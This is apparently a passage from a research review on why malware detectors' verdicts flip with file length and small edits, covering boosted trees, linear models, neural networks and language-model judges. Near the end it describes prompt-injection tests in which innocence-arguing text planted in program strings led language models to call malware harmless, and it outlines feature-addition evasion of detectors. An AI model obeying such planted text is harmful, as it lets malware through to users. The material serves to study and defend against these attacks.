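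Limits of this kind can be accidental. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) gave language models text extracted from programs and asked for a verdict. The extraction tool capped the number of strings but not their length, and it produced between 2.9 and 25.2 megabytes of text for 11 malicious files. All six models failed on all 11, and Choi counted the failures as missed malware.

### Why length moves in jumps

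Even without a cut-off, a file's measured size grows in steps as its code grows, because sections on disk come in units of 512 bytes by default. Suppose a program's code grows from 1,020 bytes to 1,030. The old version fits into two units with 4 bytes unused. The new one needs a third unit, so the stored section grows from 1,024 bytes to 1,536, with 506 unused. Ten bytes of code have made the file 512 bytes longer, and the next 506 bytes of code would not change its size.

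Most small edits do not have this effect. If the code is equally likely to end anywhere within a unit, only about 2% of ten-byte additions cross a boundary. A developer who doesn't know where the boundary is will therefore find the resulting changes hard to predict.

An EMBER record printed in *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024) includes a size field, probably that of a section, of 443,392 bytes, which is exactly 866 units of 512 bytes. The whole file is 2,261,028 bytes long, 36 bytes more than a multiple of 512, probably because some data follow the last section, where sizes need not be multiples of 512.

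The jump in size also changes the section's entropy. Assume that the code in the example has an entropy of 6 and contains no zero bytes, and that the slack is all zeros. The stored section then has an entropy of 6.01 before the edit and 4.94 after it, because a third of the section is now slack. A detector that computes entropy over the whole stored section would measure a large drop in randomness, although the code had hardly changed.

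Boosted trees add jumps of their own, because each comparison in a tree has a fixed cut-off. In the following invented example, one tree adds 0.8 to the sum for files below 60 KB and subtracts 0.2 for all others. The remaining trees contribute 1.6 in total. The detector converts the sum s to a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and calls the file malicious if p is at least 0.90.

| | Below 60 KB | 60 KB or more |
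|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on size | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| All other trees | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Probability | 0.917 | 0.802 |
| Verdict | Malicious | Harmless |

Files of 59.9 KB and 60.1 KB get different verdicts, while files of 61 KB and 600 KB get the same contribution from this tree. The two kinds of jump can also combine. Since 60 KB is exactly 120 units of 512 bytes, the ten-byte edit described above would bring a file that is one unit short up to the cut-off. Its probability would fall from 0.917 to 0.802, provided the changes in entropy and slack did not affect the other trees.

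The size tree decides the verdict only for files that are already near the threshold. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a sum of about 2.20, so crossing 60 KB changes the verdict only if the other trees contribute between about 1.40 and 2.40. If they contribute 3, the detector would call the file malicious at either size.

A real detector may contain many splits on size, each at a different point, so the score can change in uneven steps as a file grows. Some of these splits may come after another comparison. If a tree checks size only when a file has no digital signature, a signed file can grow without changing that tree's output. Growth lowers the score in this example, but training could just as well produce a tree in which growth raises it.

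### How informative size is

Training puts a split at a certain file size only if the split helps separate the malicious training files from the harmless ones. Sharma, Sahay and Kumar (2016), in *Improving the detection accuracy of unknown malware by partitioning the executables*, found that 97.18% of the malware in Malicia, a research collection, was smaller than 500 KB. This old figure makes the size difference between malicious and harmless files look large.

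Most harmless programs are small too, though. Sahay and Chaudhari (2019), in *An Efficient Detection of Malware by Naive Bayes Classifier Using GPGPU*, used malware from the same collection and 2,967 harmless programs, of which 2,360 (about 80%) were under 500 KB. Labeling every file below that size malicious would catch 97% of the malware but also flag 80% of the harmless programs. With both classes weighted equally, accuracy would be 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

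A large size is more informative in these data. About 20% of the harmless programs exceeded 500 KB, compared with 3% of the malware, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio is uncertain because the published counts disagree. Sahay and Chaudhari repeat that 97.18% of the malware was no larger than 500 KB, but they kept 11,305 of 11,355 malicious files (99.6%) after applying the same limit, which would make the ratio about 46 to one.

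*Bytes to Threats*, a newer and much larger comparison, plotted the sizes of 86,812 harmless and 114,737 malicious files and found that the two distributions largely overlapped. They differed mainly among the smallest files. Most harmless files were larger than 1,000 bytes, while some malware was as small as 512 bytes. The paper concludes that size alone cannot reliably separate malware from harmless files.

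Size can still be useful when combined with another feature. Suppose half of all malware is small and packed and half is large and unpacked, while half of all harmless programs are small and unpacked and half are large and packed. Neither size nor packing alone would help distinguish the two classes, but together they would separate them perfectly. A detector may therefore use size even when the size distributions of malware and harmless programs overlap.

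In the random forest that Dambra and colleagues trained on static features, file size and the entropy of the whole file together accounted for 0.35% of total importance, a measure of how much the model uses each feature. Byte sequences accounted for 51%, but there were 13,000 of them. If the percentages are group totals, file size and entropy were on average about 44 times as important as a single byte sequence. Section and header measurements, which can also reflect length, accounted for another 7%.

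In smaller collections, a few surface features can be enough to classify most files correctly. Choi trained a classifier on five attributes of 597 Windows files: processor type, file size, entropy, packing and the presence of a signature. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on malicious and harmless files, was 93.6%. Processor type alone gave 86.9%, because 88.3% of the 32-bit programs were malicious but only 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. Choi does not report the effect of file size separately, so its share of the remaining 6.7 points is unknown.

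Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2018), in *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks*, collected 60,098 clean and 6,290 malicious commands for PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Of the malicious commands, 3.3% were longer than 2,000 characters, compared with 0.4% of the clean ones. Malicious commands were about eight times as likely to be that long, and Hendler and colleagues considered long commands suspicious. But the collection had far more clean commands, so the long ones included roughly 240 clean commands and 210 malicious ones.

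In Hendler and colleagues' data, malicious commands were generally longer than benign ones, but there was also a peak of very short malicious commands from a trojan called Kovter, which accounted for about 8% of all the malicious commands. A detector trained on these data could learn to treat very short commands as suspicious, which would stop being useful once Kovter disappeared. Hendler and colleagues cut every command off at 1,024 characters, so their networks could not use differences in length beyond that point.

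### Testing for dependence on length

Testing a detector on malicious and harmless examples of nearly the same length shows how well it would work if length were uninformative, which size distributions and importance scores can't show. The best recent example tests for vulnerabilities, which are exploitable flaws in legitimate code, rather than malware. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, used 1,000 pairs of C or C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable function and the same function after a programmer had fixed it.

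A fix usually adds code, such as a missing check, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs. Labelling the shorter function vulnerable therefore scores 0.875 from length alone. (The paper's main text gives 0.91, but its counts agree with 0.875.) Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal values while it processes a function. For six models, the probes ranked the vulnerable function above the fixed one in 81 to 82% of pairs, which is worse than the length rule.

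To separate length from content, they grouped the pairs of functions by their difference in length. They did this for probes on 67 models and for a baseline that used only the words and symbols in each function, with more weight on the more distinctive ones.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Probes | Word baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5 to 20% | 319 | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.85 |
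| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| Vulnerable function is longer | 125 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.45 |

The last row overlaps with the others. The word baseline matched the probes on pairs whose lengths differed a lot but fell to 0.64 on pairs of nearly equal length, so much of its success came from length or something closely tied to it. The probes did better on those nearly equal pairs, with a median of 0.78. Cichoń and Dmitruk take this as evidence that the probes use content that length does not explain.

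The matched pairs alone cannot settle whether the probes used length, because the matching limited the size of the length difference but not its direction. Only 125 of the 1,000 pairs had a longer vulnerable function. Even if all 125 were among the 564 nearly equal pairs, the vulnerable function would be shorter in the other 439 of those, or 78%. The length rule would therefore score at least 0.78 on the nearly equal pairs, not the 0.5 that the paper gives for length. This does not prove that the probes used length, because a probe may be unable to detect a difference of one or two per cent.

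The pairs in the last row are a stricter test because the length rule is always wrong on them. The probes fell to a median of 0.55 on these pairs, close to guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes depend on code that a fix adds and do not recognise fixes that remove code. They trained the probes on all the pairs, in which length was informative, and none on matched pairs only.

The same design would work for malware with some changes. Malicious programs have no fixed version, so a researcher would have to pair each one with an unrelated harmless program of almost the same size. The malicious file would be the larger one in half of the pairs, so that consistently favoring larger or smaller files gives no advantage. The researcher would then measure the share of pairs in which the malicious file scores higher. For randomly chosen pairs of one malicious and one harmless file, this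 share is the AUROC. A clear drop from random to matched pairs would suggest that the detector relies on file size, but wouldn't prove it, because matching by size can also change the mix of packers and malware families.

No published study appears to have tested a malware detector in this way, but some researchers have restricted both classes to the same range of file sizes. *HilEnT* (2026) limited both the malicious and the harmless files in its own collection to 5 MB. *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025) excluded files smaller than 2 MB or larger than 50 MB to align the two size distributions. A shared range doesn't ensure that the distributions match, because the malware could still cluster near 3 MB and the harmless files near 30 MB. The 2 MB minimum also excludes most ordinary programs, if the sizes in *Binary-30K* are typical.

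Sharma and colleagues came closer to matching files by size, but for a different purpose. They had noticed that malware made with the same construction kit varied in size by no more than 5 KB, so they divided their files into 100 groups, each covering a 5 KB range, and chose the most informative machine instructions separately for each group. Accuracy rose from 78.33% to 87.02%. *Grouping the executables to detect malwares with high accuracy* (Sahay and Sharma, 2016) also grouped files by size and reported accuracy of up to 99.11%.

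The detectors may still have used size to achieve these gains. Files in one group have nearly the same length, so the instructions chosen for that group cannot simply indicate whether a program is long or short. But malware may be much more common in some groups than in others, and a detector that treats each group separately can learn those differences. Grouping also creates another kind of jump. Sahay and Chaudhari trained a separate model for nearly every group, so a program that grew past a multiple of 5 KB was judged by a different model.

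Choi ran the closest recent substitute for a matched test on malware, selecting the quarter of the files on which the five-attribute classifier was least certain. These were 300 Windows and Linux programs, half of them malicious. The classifier's accuracy was 71.0% on them, compared with 91.2% on the whole collection. The accuracy of the six language models, when asked directly for a verdict, fell by 0.2 to 5.8 points, to between 84.0% and 94.0%. The models therefore cannot have relied only on the five attributes in the way the classifier did. But the check cannot show how much any of them relied on length, because the selected files were not matched by size and the check treats all five attributes together.

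## Why a small edit can cross the decision threshold

A detector calls a file malicious if its score s is at or above a threshold t. An edit that changes the score by d flips the verdict if s and s + d fall on opposite sides of t. The detector's design affects how large d is, but any detector will have some files that score close enough to t for a small d to change the verdict.

### Distance from the threshold

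Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a general form of this rule for classifiers that give every class its own score and choose the highest. The margin is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. A change to the input can alter the winner only if

margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where Δ lists the changes in the class scores and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the winner leads by 2, for example, the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the winner by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1. Then ‖Δ‖ is √2, and √2 × √2 = 2. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a flip, because a large change can also increase the winner's lead.

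Kalita and Singh also tested whether flips reveal mistakes that a classifier's confidence does not reveal. They made mild changes to images, such as slight rotation or blurring. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change in the scores predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. If malware detectors behave similarly, a flip after a trivial edit mainly shows that the file was near the threshold, and is little help in telling which of the two verdicts was right.

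Some direct evidence comes from malware. In one of Choi's designs, a language model listed claims about a file and a fixed rule converted them into points. Choi ran this ten times on each of 59 files. The claims varied between runs of the same file, which changed some verdicts. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Windows files whose verdicts changed were a median of 0.28 points from the threshold, compared with 3.40 for files whose verdicts were stable. With GLM-5.2, the medians were 0.80 and 3.30. Linux files showed no such difference in distance, but on both Windows and Linux, scores varied more for files whose verdicts changed. Both the distance from the threshold and the size of the change in score therefore seem to matter, although 30 Windows files are a small sample.

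A small edit probably will not change the verdict on most files, because a good detector gives few files a middling score. In EMBER's test set of 200,000 files, only about 5,200 malicious and 900 harmless ones scored between the thresholds for false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. The share of such files is likely to be higher in practice, since EMBER leaves out files on which antivirus products disagreed.

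Kalita and Singh's rule can also identify verdicts that ordinary edits are unlikely to change. To apply it to malware, a vendor would make a set of ordinary edits to each of 199 files and record the largest change in each file's score. The 190th smallest of these changes would be the safety distance. The chance that a new file's score is further than this from the threshold and the same kinds of edits still change its verdict would be at most 5%. The vendor wouldn't need to know which files are malicious. The guarantee held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's test runs on images, but it requires new files and edits to resemble the ones used for calibration, and malware changes constantly.

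### How harmless additions cancel suspicious evidence

A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features present in a file:

s = b + Σ wᵢ

Here b is a starting value and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. In the invented example below, the detector converts the sum to a probability with the formula from the size-split example and again uses a threshold of 0.90. The developer makes one edit, adding a version resource, which is a block of text that gives a program's name, publisher and version number.

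| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Imports a function that writes to another program's memory | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Has a high-entropy section | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Has no digital signature | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Has a version resource | 0 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Probability | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| Verdict | Malicious | Harmless |

The version resource has a negative weight because it was more common in the harmless training files. The edit removes none of the suspicious features, and the program can still write to another program's memory. But the detector adds the weights, so any negative weight can offset any positive one, even if the two features are unrelated.

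The threshold again corresponds to a sum of about 2.20, so this file was only 0.20 above it. A file with a sum of 5 would need ten additions of the same weight to flip its verdict, yet its probability of 0.993 is only slightly higher than 0.917. The sum is the better measure of a file's distance from the threshold because probabilities near 1 understate it.

Verdicts on files with strong evidence on both sides deserve particular caution because a small edit can flip them. *Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) defines a flip margin as half the difference between the evidence for a decision and the evidence against it. A file with 10 units of evidence for malice and 8 against has a margin of 1, while a file with 18 for and none against has a margin of 9, although both total 18. A packed program with a valid signature might resemble the first file. If an edit weakened the evidence for malice by a quarter,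 the first file's verdict would flip but the second's would not.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that simple neural networks for detecting Android malware have the same weakness in their first layer. These detectors record which of 10,000 strings, such as permissions and function names, occur in an app. In one network, each of the 200 first-layer units adds up its own weights for the strings present and outputs zero if the total is negative. Added strings with negative weights can therefore switch off a unit that had responded to malicious features, which the paper calls cancellation. It also describes accumulation, in which many added strings each slightly raise the output of units that favour a harmless verdict. Adding harmless code to malicious apps reduced how often the units that favour a malicious verdict were active, from 28% of cases to 13%.

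Scores based on shares have a similar problem. *AsmRAG* (2026) compares each function in a program with known malicious and harmless functions, and scores the program by the share of its functions that look malicious. Adding harmless functions lowers this score by increasing the total, although the paper presents the score as resistant to dilution. If 10 of 50 functions look malicious, the score is 0.20. If 30 harmless functions are added, the same 10 give a score of 0.125. *AsmRAG* leaves out standard library functions before computing the share, but this prevents dilution only by functions it recognises as library code.

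Spam filters showed this weakness long before. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages from Microsoft's email service Hotmail. Both filters added up a weight for each word in a message and compared the total with a threshold. In one of them, a naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word was

w = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

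A word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam exactly cancels a word with the opposite ratio. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 above the threshold. Adding words with weights totalling −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. For either filter, 150 or fewer well-chosen words were enough, and 30 or fewer were enough when Lowd and Meek could test words on the filter first.

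The other filter, a maximum entropy model, missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail. But in the tests with access to the filter, adding only 9 words defeated it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Its most negative weight was almost five times as large as that of naive Bayes, so a single word could move the score much further. Retraining on altered messages brought both filters back to roughly their original performance.

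### Trees and networks that keep the strongest signal

In a linear model, adding a feature changes the score by the same amount in every file. In a detector built from decision trees, the effect depends on which comparisons the file reaches, so the same edit can change the scores of two files by quite different amounts, even if those scores were equal before.

Despite this unevenness, harmless content can still outweigh suspicious evidence, because a detector with many trees combines their results. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested PDFRATE, an online service that scored PDF documents using a random forest of 1,000 trees and 202 features. They added content that PDF readers ignore to 100 malicious documents. They could freely change about a sixth of the features and increase another sixth. The scores fell from almost 100% to a median of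 about 33%, or about 28% when they knew more about the service's training data and method. If the score is the share of trees that vote malicious, as is usual in a random forest, about two thirds of the trees had changed their votes.

PDFRATE's features also depended on one another, which made the effects of an edit hard to control. For instance, a longer author name increased the file size and changed the relative positions of other items in the document. One edit could therefore change the results of several apparently unrelated comparisons.

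Extra windows cannot lower the maximum outputs that MalConv keeps, which limits cancellation. Herzog and colleagues tested an Android detector that also keeps only the strongest signals. For a typical malicious app, about two thirds of the 7,694 available fragments of harmless code left the score unchanged, because none of their signals were stronger than those already present.

The remaining fragments could still lower the score, because the final stage gave some signals negative weights. The additions left the units that push towards a malicious verdict unchanged, but the units that push towards a harmless one were active in 71% of cases, up from 63%. When the fragments were chosen with full knowledge of the model, this was enough to flip the verdict on 96.5% of the malware the detector had caught. Keeping the strongest signals preserves suspicious evidence within the network, but other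 signals can still outweigh it.

### Names that share a slot

Detectors that hash names can also respond to an edit for reasons unrelated to the added feature, because hashing can put unrelated names in the same slot (a collision). Anderson and Roth's EMBER measurements assign the names of imported functions to 1,024 slots and library names to 256. If the hashing rule spreads names evenly, a program with 41 imported functions, like the specimen file, has about a 56% chance that at least two of them share a slot.

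The detector cannot distinguish between names that share a slot, so it learns one response to all of them. If a developer starts using a harmless function whose name shares a slot with that of a function common in malware, the score may rise as if the program had imported the other function. A name that never occurred in the training data also lands in some slot and gets the response the detector learned for that slot.

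On average, collisions seem to do little harm. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), which tried the method on spam filtering, reports that groups of features hashed separately are very unlikely to interfere much with one another. *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) notes that collisions generally help curb overfitting in advertising models. A collision could still have a noticeable effect on a single file near the threshold. Collisions are more likely where there are fewer slots. EMBER has only 50 slots for section sizes and assigns each size to a slot by section name, so a compiler that names its sections differently can put the same size in a different slot.

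The usual alternative is a fixed list of names chosen during training, and the detector ignores any name not on it. Herzog and colleagues found that a list of 10,000 strings covered a median of only 27% of the strings in later Android apps. Many edits therefore have no effect on such a detector, but adding a listed string can still affect it.

### How one changed line spreads through a file

A detector of compiled programs receives the compiler's output, which may change much more than the source code did. The Chromium Projects' *Software Updates* describes this problem for Google's Chrome browser, whose developers wanted to make its updates smaller. Adding a few lines, such as a check that a number is within range, moves all the code that follows. Compiled code is also full of addresses that point to other code and data, roughly half a million in a program the size of chrome.dll, and a few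 source changes can alter almost all of them.

For one Chrome update, a general comparison tool used 704,512 bytes to describe the differences between the old and new versions, while a tool designed to account for moved addresses used 78,848. Nearly nine tenths of the first description was therefore unnecessary, presumably because it mostly recorded the side effects of moved code.

Alignment can contain these effects or spread them further. Compilers usually start each function at a multiple of 16 bytes, so the filler between two functions may absorb a short addition. If it doesn't, the later functions move, and the slack bytes at the end of the section may absorb that movement. If there is too little slack, the following sections move by 512 bytes. Because MalConv reads the file in 500-byte windows, this shifts their contents by 12 bytes relative to the window boundaries. A pattern that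 was in one window may now be split across two, and the network's strongest signals can change even in parts of the program the developer didn't edit.

The compiler may also copy a short function into each place that calls it, a step called inlining. Because this decision depends partly on the function's size, one added line can reverse it and change the code of every caller. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (2025) notes that a separate copy of the function may also remain in the file.

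*N2NMatcher* (2026) measured how far different build settings rearrange the functions of the same source code. It counted functions that overlapped with functions in another build but had no exact counterpart there. The share was 33.5% when only the compiler differed, 46.3% when only the optimisation level differed and 53.3% when both did. A one-line edit with unchanged build settings would normally affect far fewer functions.

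Kopriva (2021), in *Architecture, compilers and black magic*, tested how a small edit affects detection by antivirus products. Kopriva wrote a small program that ran code from a known attack tool, built it with two compilers in 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and submitted the files to VirusTotal. Kopriva then increased the memory the program requested by about a kilobyte, which did not change its behavior, and rebuilt it. The number of products that flagged the program changed, and the change differed between the compilers. The products combine learned detectors with other checks, so the test cannot show which component responded. It also cannot show how common such changes are, because it used only one malicious program.

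### Accidental and searched changes

An attacker can search for edits that lower a detector's score, whereas a developer fixing a bug does not choose the edit for its effect on the detector. Suppose that each of 100 additions moves a linear model's sum by 0.05, with up and down equally likely. The movements mostly cancel, and the total change is usually within about 0.5 of zero. If someone instead selects 100 additions that all lower the sum, it falls by 5. The random additions would sometimes flip the verdict on the example file, which has a sum of 2.4, while the selected ones would also flip verdicts on files that started far above the threshold.

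Herzog and colleagues took malicious Android apps that the detectors had caught and compared adding code at random with adding code chosen by a search. They added at most 100 fragments of code from harmless apps and stopped as soon as the verdict changed. The averages below leave out detectors whose design prevents additions from lowering the score.

| How the fragments were chosen | Share of caught malware that then passed as harmless |
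|---|---|
| At random from all fragments | 62.3% |
| At random from fragments that change the detector's input | 82.8% |
| By two search methods that use the detector's responses | 61.3% and 89.5% |
| By a search with full knowledge of the model | 96.4% |

The figures for random fragments are high partly because each app's verdict had up to 100 chances to flip, so they do not measure how likely a single ordinary edit is to change a verdict. Random additions can also push scores mainly in one direction, depending on their source. Code from harmless apps tends to carry features that favour a harmless verdict, whereas Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. They suggest that this was because many spam messages already contained random words.

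Basciano and colleagues tested an edit that is closer to an accidental change. They made the file descriptions that their language-model detectors read 10% longer, without searching for an addition that would change the verdict. Between 1.4% and 18% of decisions changed, depending on the detector's design.

A flip rate of this kind estimates how stable verdicts are for a particular mix of files and edits. A low rate does not show that a detector can withstand an attacker, because the few edits that do flip a verdict may be easy to find. A successful search for such edits does not show that a developer is likely to make one by chance. Most searches also start with malware that a detector has caught, so they provide little evidence of how often a routine update makes a harmless program look malicious.

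Changes found by searching for a way to fool a classifier may be detectable in a way that accidental changes are not. When Kalita and Singh deliberately altered images to cause mistakes, the classifier was often confident in its wrong answers, but those answers were unusually likely to change after a further mild alteration. Stability under mild alterations separated the deliberately altered images from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who also searched for stability could evade this check, but would succeed much less often in causing mistakes.

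## Language models as malware judges

Unlike the detectors described so far, which work on numbers or raw bytes, a language model works on text, so other tools must first describe the program in words. Its training included large amounts of code and writing about code, so it might judge a program by what it does, as a human analyst would, and rely less on the program's size or compiler.

### From program to text

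A parser lists the file's headers, sections and imported functions, and another tool collects its readable strings. Many systems also use a decompiler, often the free program Ghidra, to reconstruct approximate C code from the machine instructions. The full code of a large program is too long or too costly for a model to read, so the system selects part of it. The system then sends all this text to the model with a question, such as whether the program is malware. The model replies with a written verdict or with a probability for each permitted answer.

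The description of the EMBER specimen file might state that it is small and unsigned, has a code section with an entropy of 6.37, and imports GetTickCount. Three of these four facts are surface features, and the model receives them along with any code.

Compilation discards variable names and types, so decompilers have to guess them, and different decompilers can produce different code from the same program. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, compiled 100 C programs, half of them malicious, and ran both Ghidra and another decompiler, RetDec, on each. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 71.8% on Ghidra's code and 61.1% on RetDec's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with RetDec, at 90.3% against 83.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.9% with either. The choice of decompiler alone could therefore change the verdict on the same program. Giving the models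 both versions raised the scores of four of the five cheaper models, mostly because they missed less malware. These scores may be too high, because the malware came from a public collection and included famous families such as Mirai, which may have been in the models' training data.

Code length can also affect which functions the model reads. Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-CPG*, rank a program's functions with the formula

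priority = 0.25 P + 0.50 B + 0.25 C

Here P measures how prominent the function is as a caller of other functions. B is 1 if the function calls Windows or another outside library and is at the edge of the program's own network of calls, and 0 otherwise. C is the logarithm of the function's length divided by that of the longest function in the program. The model starts with the top tenth of the functions, up to a maximum of 75, and can then request up to 30 others.

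Suppose a function has 1,000 characters of decompiled code and the longest function in the program has 10,000. The shorter function's C is 0.75. If an update adds an unrelated function of a million characters, the shorter function's C falls to 0.50. The other old functions' length terms shrink in the same proportion, so P and B count for more and the ranking can change. The highest-scoring model in the study read only about 40 functions per program, out of an average of about 1,000, so a change in the ranking could affect which ones it reads.

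### A description without the known shortcuts

Basciano and colleagues tried to remove the surface features that revealed the source of a file. They left out the year of compilation and the toolchain name, which had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.78 to 0.80 in the pilot, as well as file names and processor types. They replaced exact sizes and entropies with broad classes, and gave neutral labels to standard section names and non-Windows libraries. They also matched the harmless files to the malware by file type and by whether the programs were 32-bit or 64-bit.

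The main model, CLM-8B, is a System One decision model, a type that first appeared in September 2026. It reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without generating text. For each file, Basciano and colleagues gave it a summary and up to 16 decompiled functions. The test set held 4,703 malicious and 6,126 harmless files.

The study compared three ways of getting a score from the model. The simplest was to ask whether the program was malware. The second was to ask 32 narrower questions and train boosted trees to combine the answers. Of these questions, 28 were about harmful behaviours, such as recording keystrokes, and four were about signs of harmless software. The third was to train a small classifier on the model's embedding, the list of numbers in which it encodes the text, instead of using its answers.

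The single question worked poorly, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.40 to 0.86 across 13 models and was 0.72 for CLM-8B. The 32 questions raised CLM-8B's AUROC to 0.976, and the embedding raised it to 0.994. But the trees and the small classifier were trained on labelled files from the same collections, so they could pick up shortcuts like any other learned detector. When Basciano and colleagues combined the 32 answers with a fixed rule instead of a trained one, all 13 models did worse. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models recognised harmful behaviour much better when asked about it piece by piece.

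Removing the known shortcuts barely affected the embedding classifier, and restoring the original details raised its AUROC by only 0.0012. Another test makes it doubtful that the classifier judged behaviour instead. Given one part of the summary at a time, it did nearly as well with the list of sections alone as with the whole summary, with an AUROC at most 0.017 lower. That list gives the number of sections, their rough sizes and entropies, and whether the program may write to them or run them, but no code or imported functions. Some of this is probably fair evidence, since packing leaves traces in the sections, but most of it consists of surface features.

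A simple statistical model that used only the facts in the summary, without a language model, had an AUROC of 0.990, so the language model's advantage on these files was small. The length of the text may also have been a new shortcut. In a trial run, descriptions of harmless programs averaged 6,229 tokens (word fragments) and those of malware 4,385. Basciano and colleagues note that matching the descriptions by length would isolate this effect.

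### How stable the answers are

Basciano and colleagues also changed the input in ways that should not affect the verdict. They reworded the questions in ten ways, and separately made the descriptions 10% longer by adding imports and strings typical of harmless software. The table shows the share of CLM-8B's decisions that changed.

| Change | Single verdict question | 32 questions | Embedding | 32 questions and embedding combined |
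|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question reworded | 26.14% | 23.40% | 23.22% | 18.81% |
| Description 10% longer | 1.40% | 18.03% | 11.52% | 8.59% |

Rewording the verdict question changed about a quarter of the answers, even though the file stayed the same. Random variation cannot explain this, because repeating the same request changed only 0.55% of them. Reversing the question to ask whether the program was harmless changed 1.31%. Other models were much less consistent, and one changed 61.88% of its verdicts when the question was reversed. A vendor can make the answers repeatable by always using the same wording, but still wouldn't know which wording gives the right answers.

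The 1.40% for longer descriptions may be low partly because the answers to the single question depended little on the file. A detector that gave every file the same answer would never change a verdict. With a threshold set to misjudge about 1% of harmless files, this method caught only 8.82% of the malware. The more accurate methods were less stable because their thresholds lay where small changes in the score could change the verdict.

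Text inside a program can also influence the model, because the tools copy strings from the file into the description. Basciano and colleagues added text arguing for a harmless verdict to the descriptions. The added text shifted 70.50% of CLM-8B's verdicts on malware towards harmless, but only 11.05% of the answers to the 32 questions. They explain that a general claim of innocence doesn't answer a question about a specific behaviour.

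The added text changed each answer to the 32 questions only slightly, which made the questions look much safer than they were. The trees that combined the answers added up many small changes in the same direction, and the share of malware they caught fell from 59.5% to 1.5%. Herzog and colleagues found a similar accumulation in Android detectors. The embedding classifier's detection rate fell less, from 88% to 72%, but it also flagged 23.26% of the harmless files that contained the added text.

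Basciano and colleagues wrote a defensive filter that detects text addressed to an analyst and adds a warning line to the description, but the warning itself became a shortcut for the classifiers. The filter recognised all 14 of their prepared texts. On ordinary files, however, it raised a warning for 16.67% of the harmless programs and only 2.00% of the malware, so the trained classifiers treated the warning as a sign of a harmless file. With the warning line in place, the embedding classifier caught only 33% of the malware that contained the added text. Basciano and colleagues advise showing the warning to the analyst and keeping it out of the model's input.

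Models that write out their verdicts can be misled too. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that an innocent-sounding narrative in an unused section of a file changed 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 malicious verdicts to harmless. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often kept the malicious verdict but lowered its severity or their confidence in it.

### Accuracy of recent models

Choi tested six models in July and August 2026, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. When asked directly for a verdict on Windows files, the models had an average balanced accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 93.6% for Choi's classifier based on five surface attributes. On Linux files, the models averaged 90.9% and the classifier 88.8%. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on files from the same collection. Still, a model can score above 90% on these Windows files without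 understanding any code, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the language models understood it.

Choi's tests with altered descriptions are more informative. They covered 182 files and three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2. Removing fields that listed suspicious indicators lowered the share of malware caught by 10 percentage points. Adding a large amount of unrelated material had no clear overall effect on malware detection, but the share of harmless files labelled correctly fell by 5.5 to 11 points. These results suggest that longer descriptions can cause false alarms even when the added material is irrelevant to whether a file is malicious.

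The same model can also give different verdicts on the same file. When Choi ran the direct test ten times on 30 Windows files, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decision on whether to raise an alert was consistent for 21 files, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's for 26 and GLM-5.2's for 27. Some verdict changes that follow a small edit to a program may therefore not be caused by the edit.

Language models asked to judge decompiled code have so far done worse than ordinary learned detectors. Basciano and colleagues quote results from Chawla and Prasad's *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 98.5% for boosted trees. On malware from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 64.2% accurate. Chawla and Prasad conclude that standard language models cannot yet replace antivirus software.

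In a broader comparison published in November 2026, Sava and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 600 Windows files. The models could label a file harmless, malicious or suspicious, and suspicious files went on to further analysis. The highest-scoring model labelled 65% of the malware malicious, 12% suspicious and 23% harmless. It cleared 94% of the harmless files. The boosted trees on EMBER2024 caught 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they were tested on different files and had been trained for the task.

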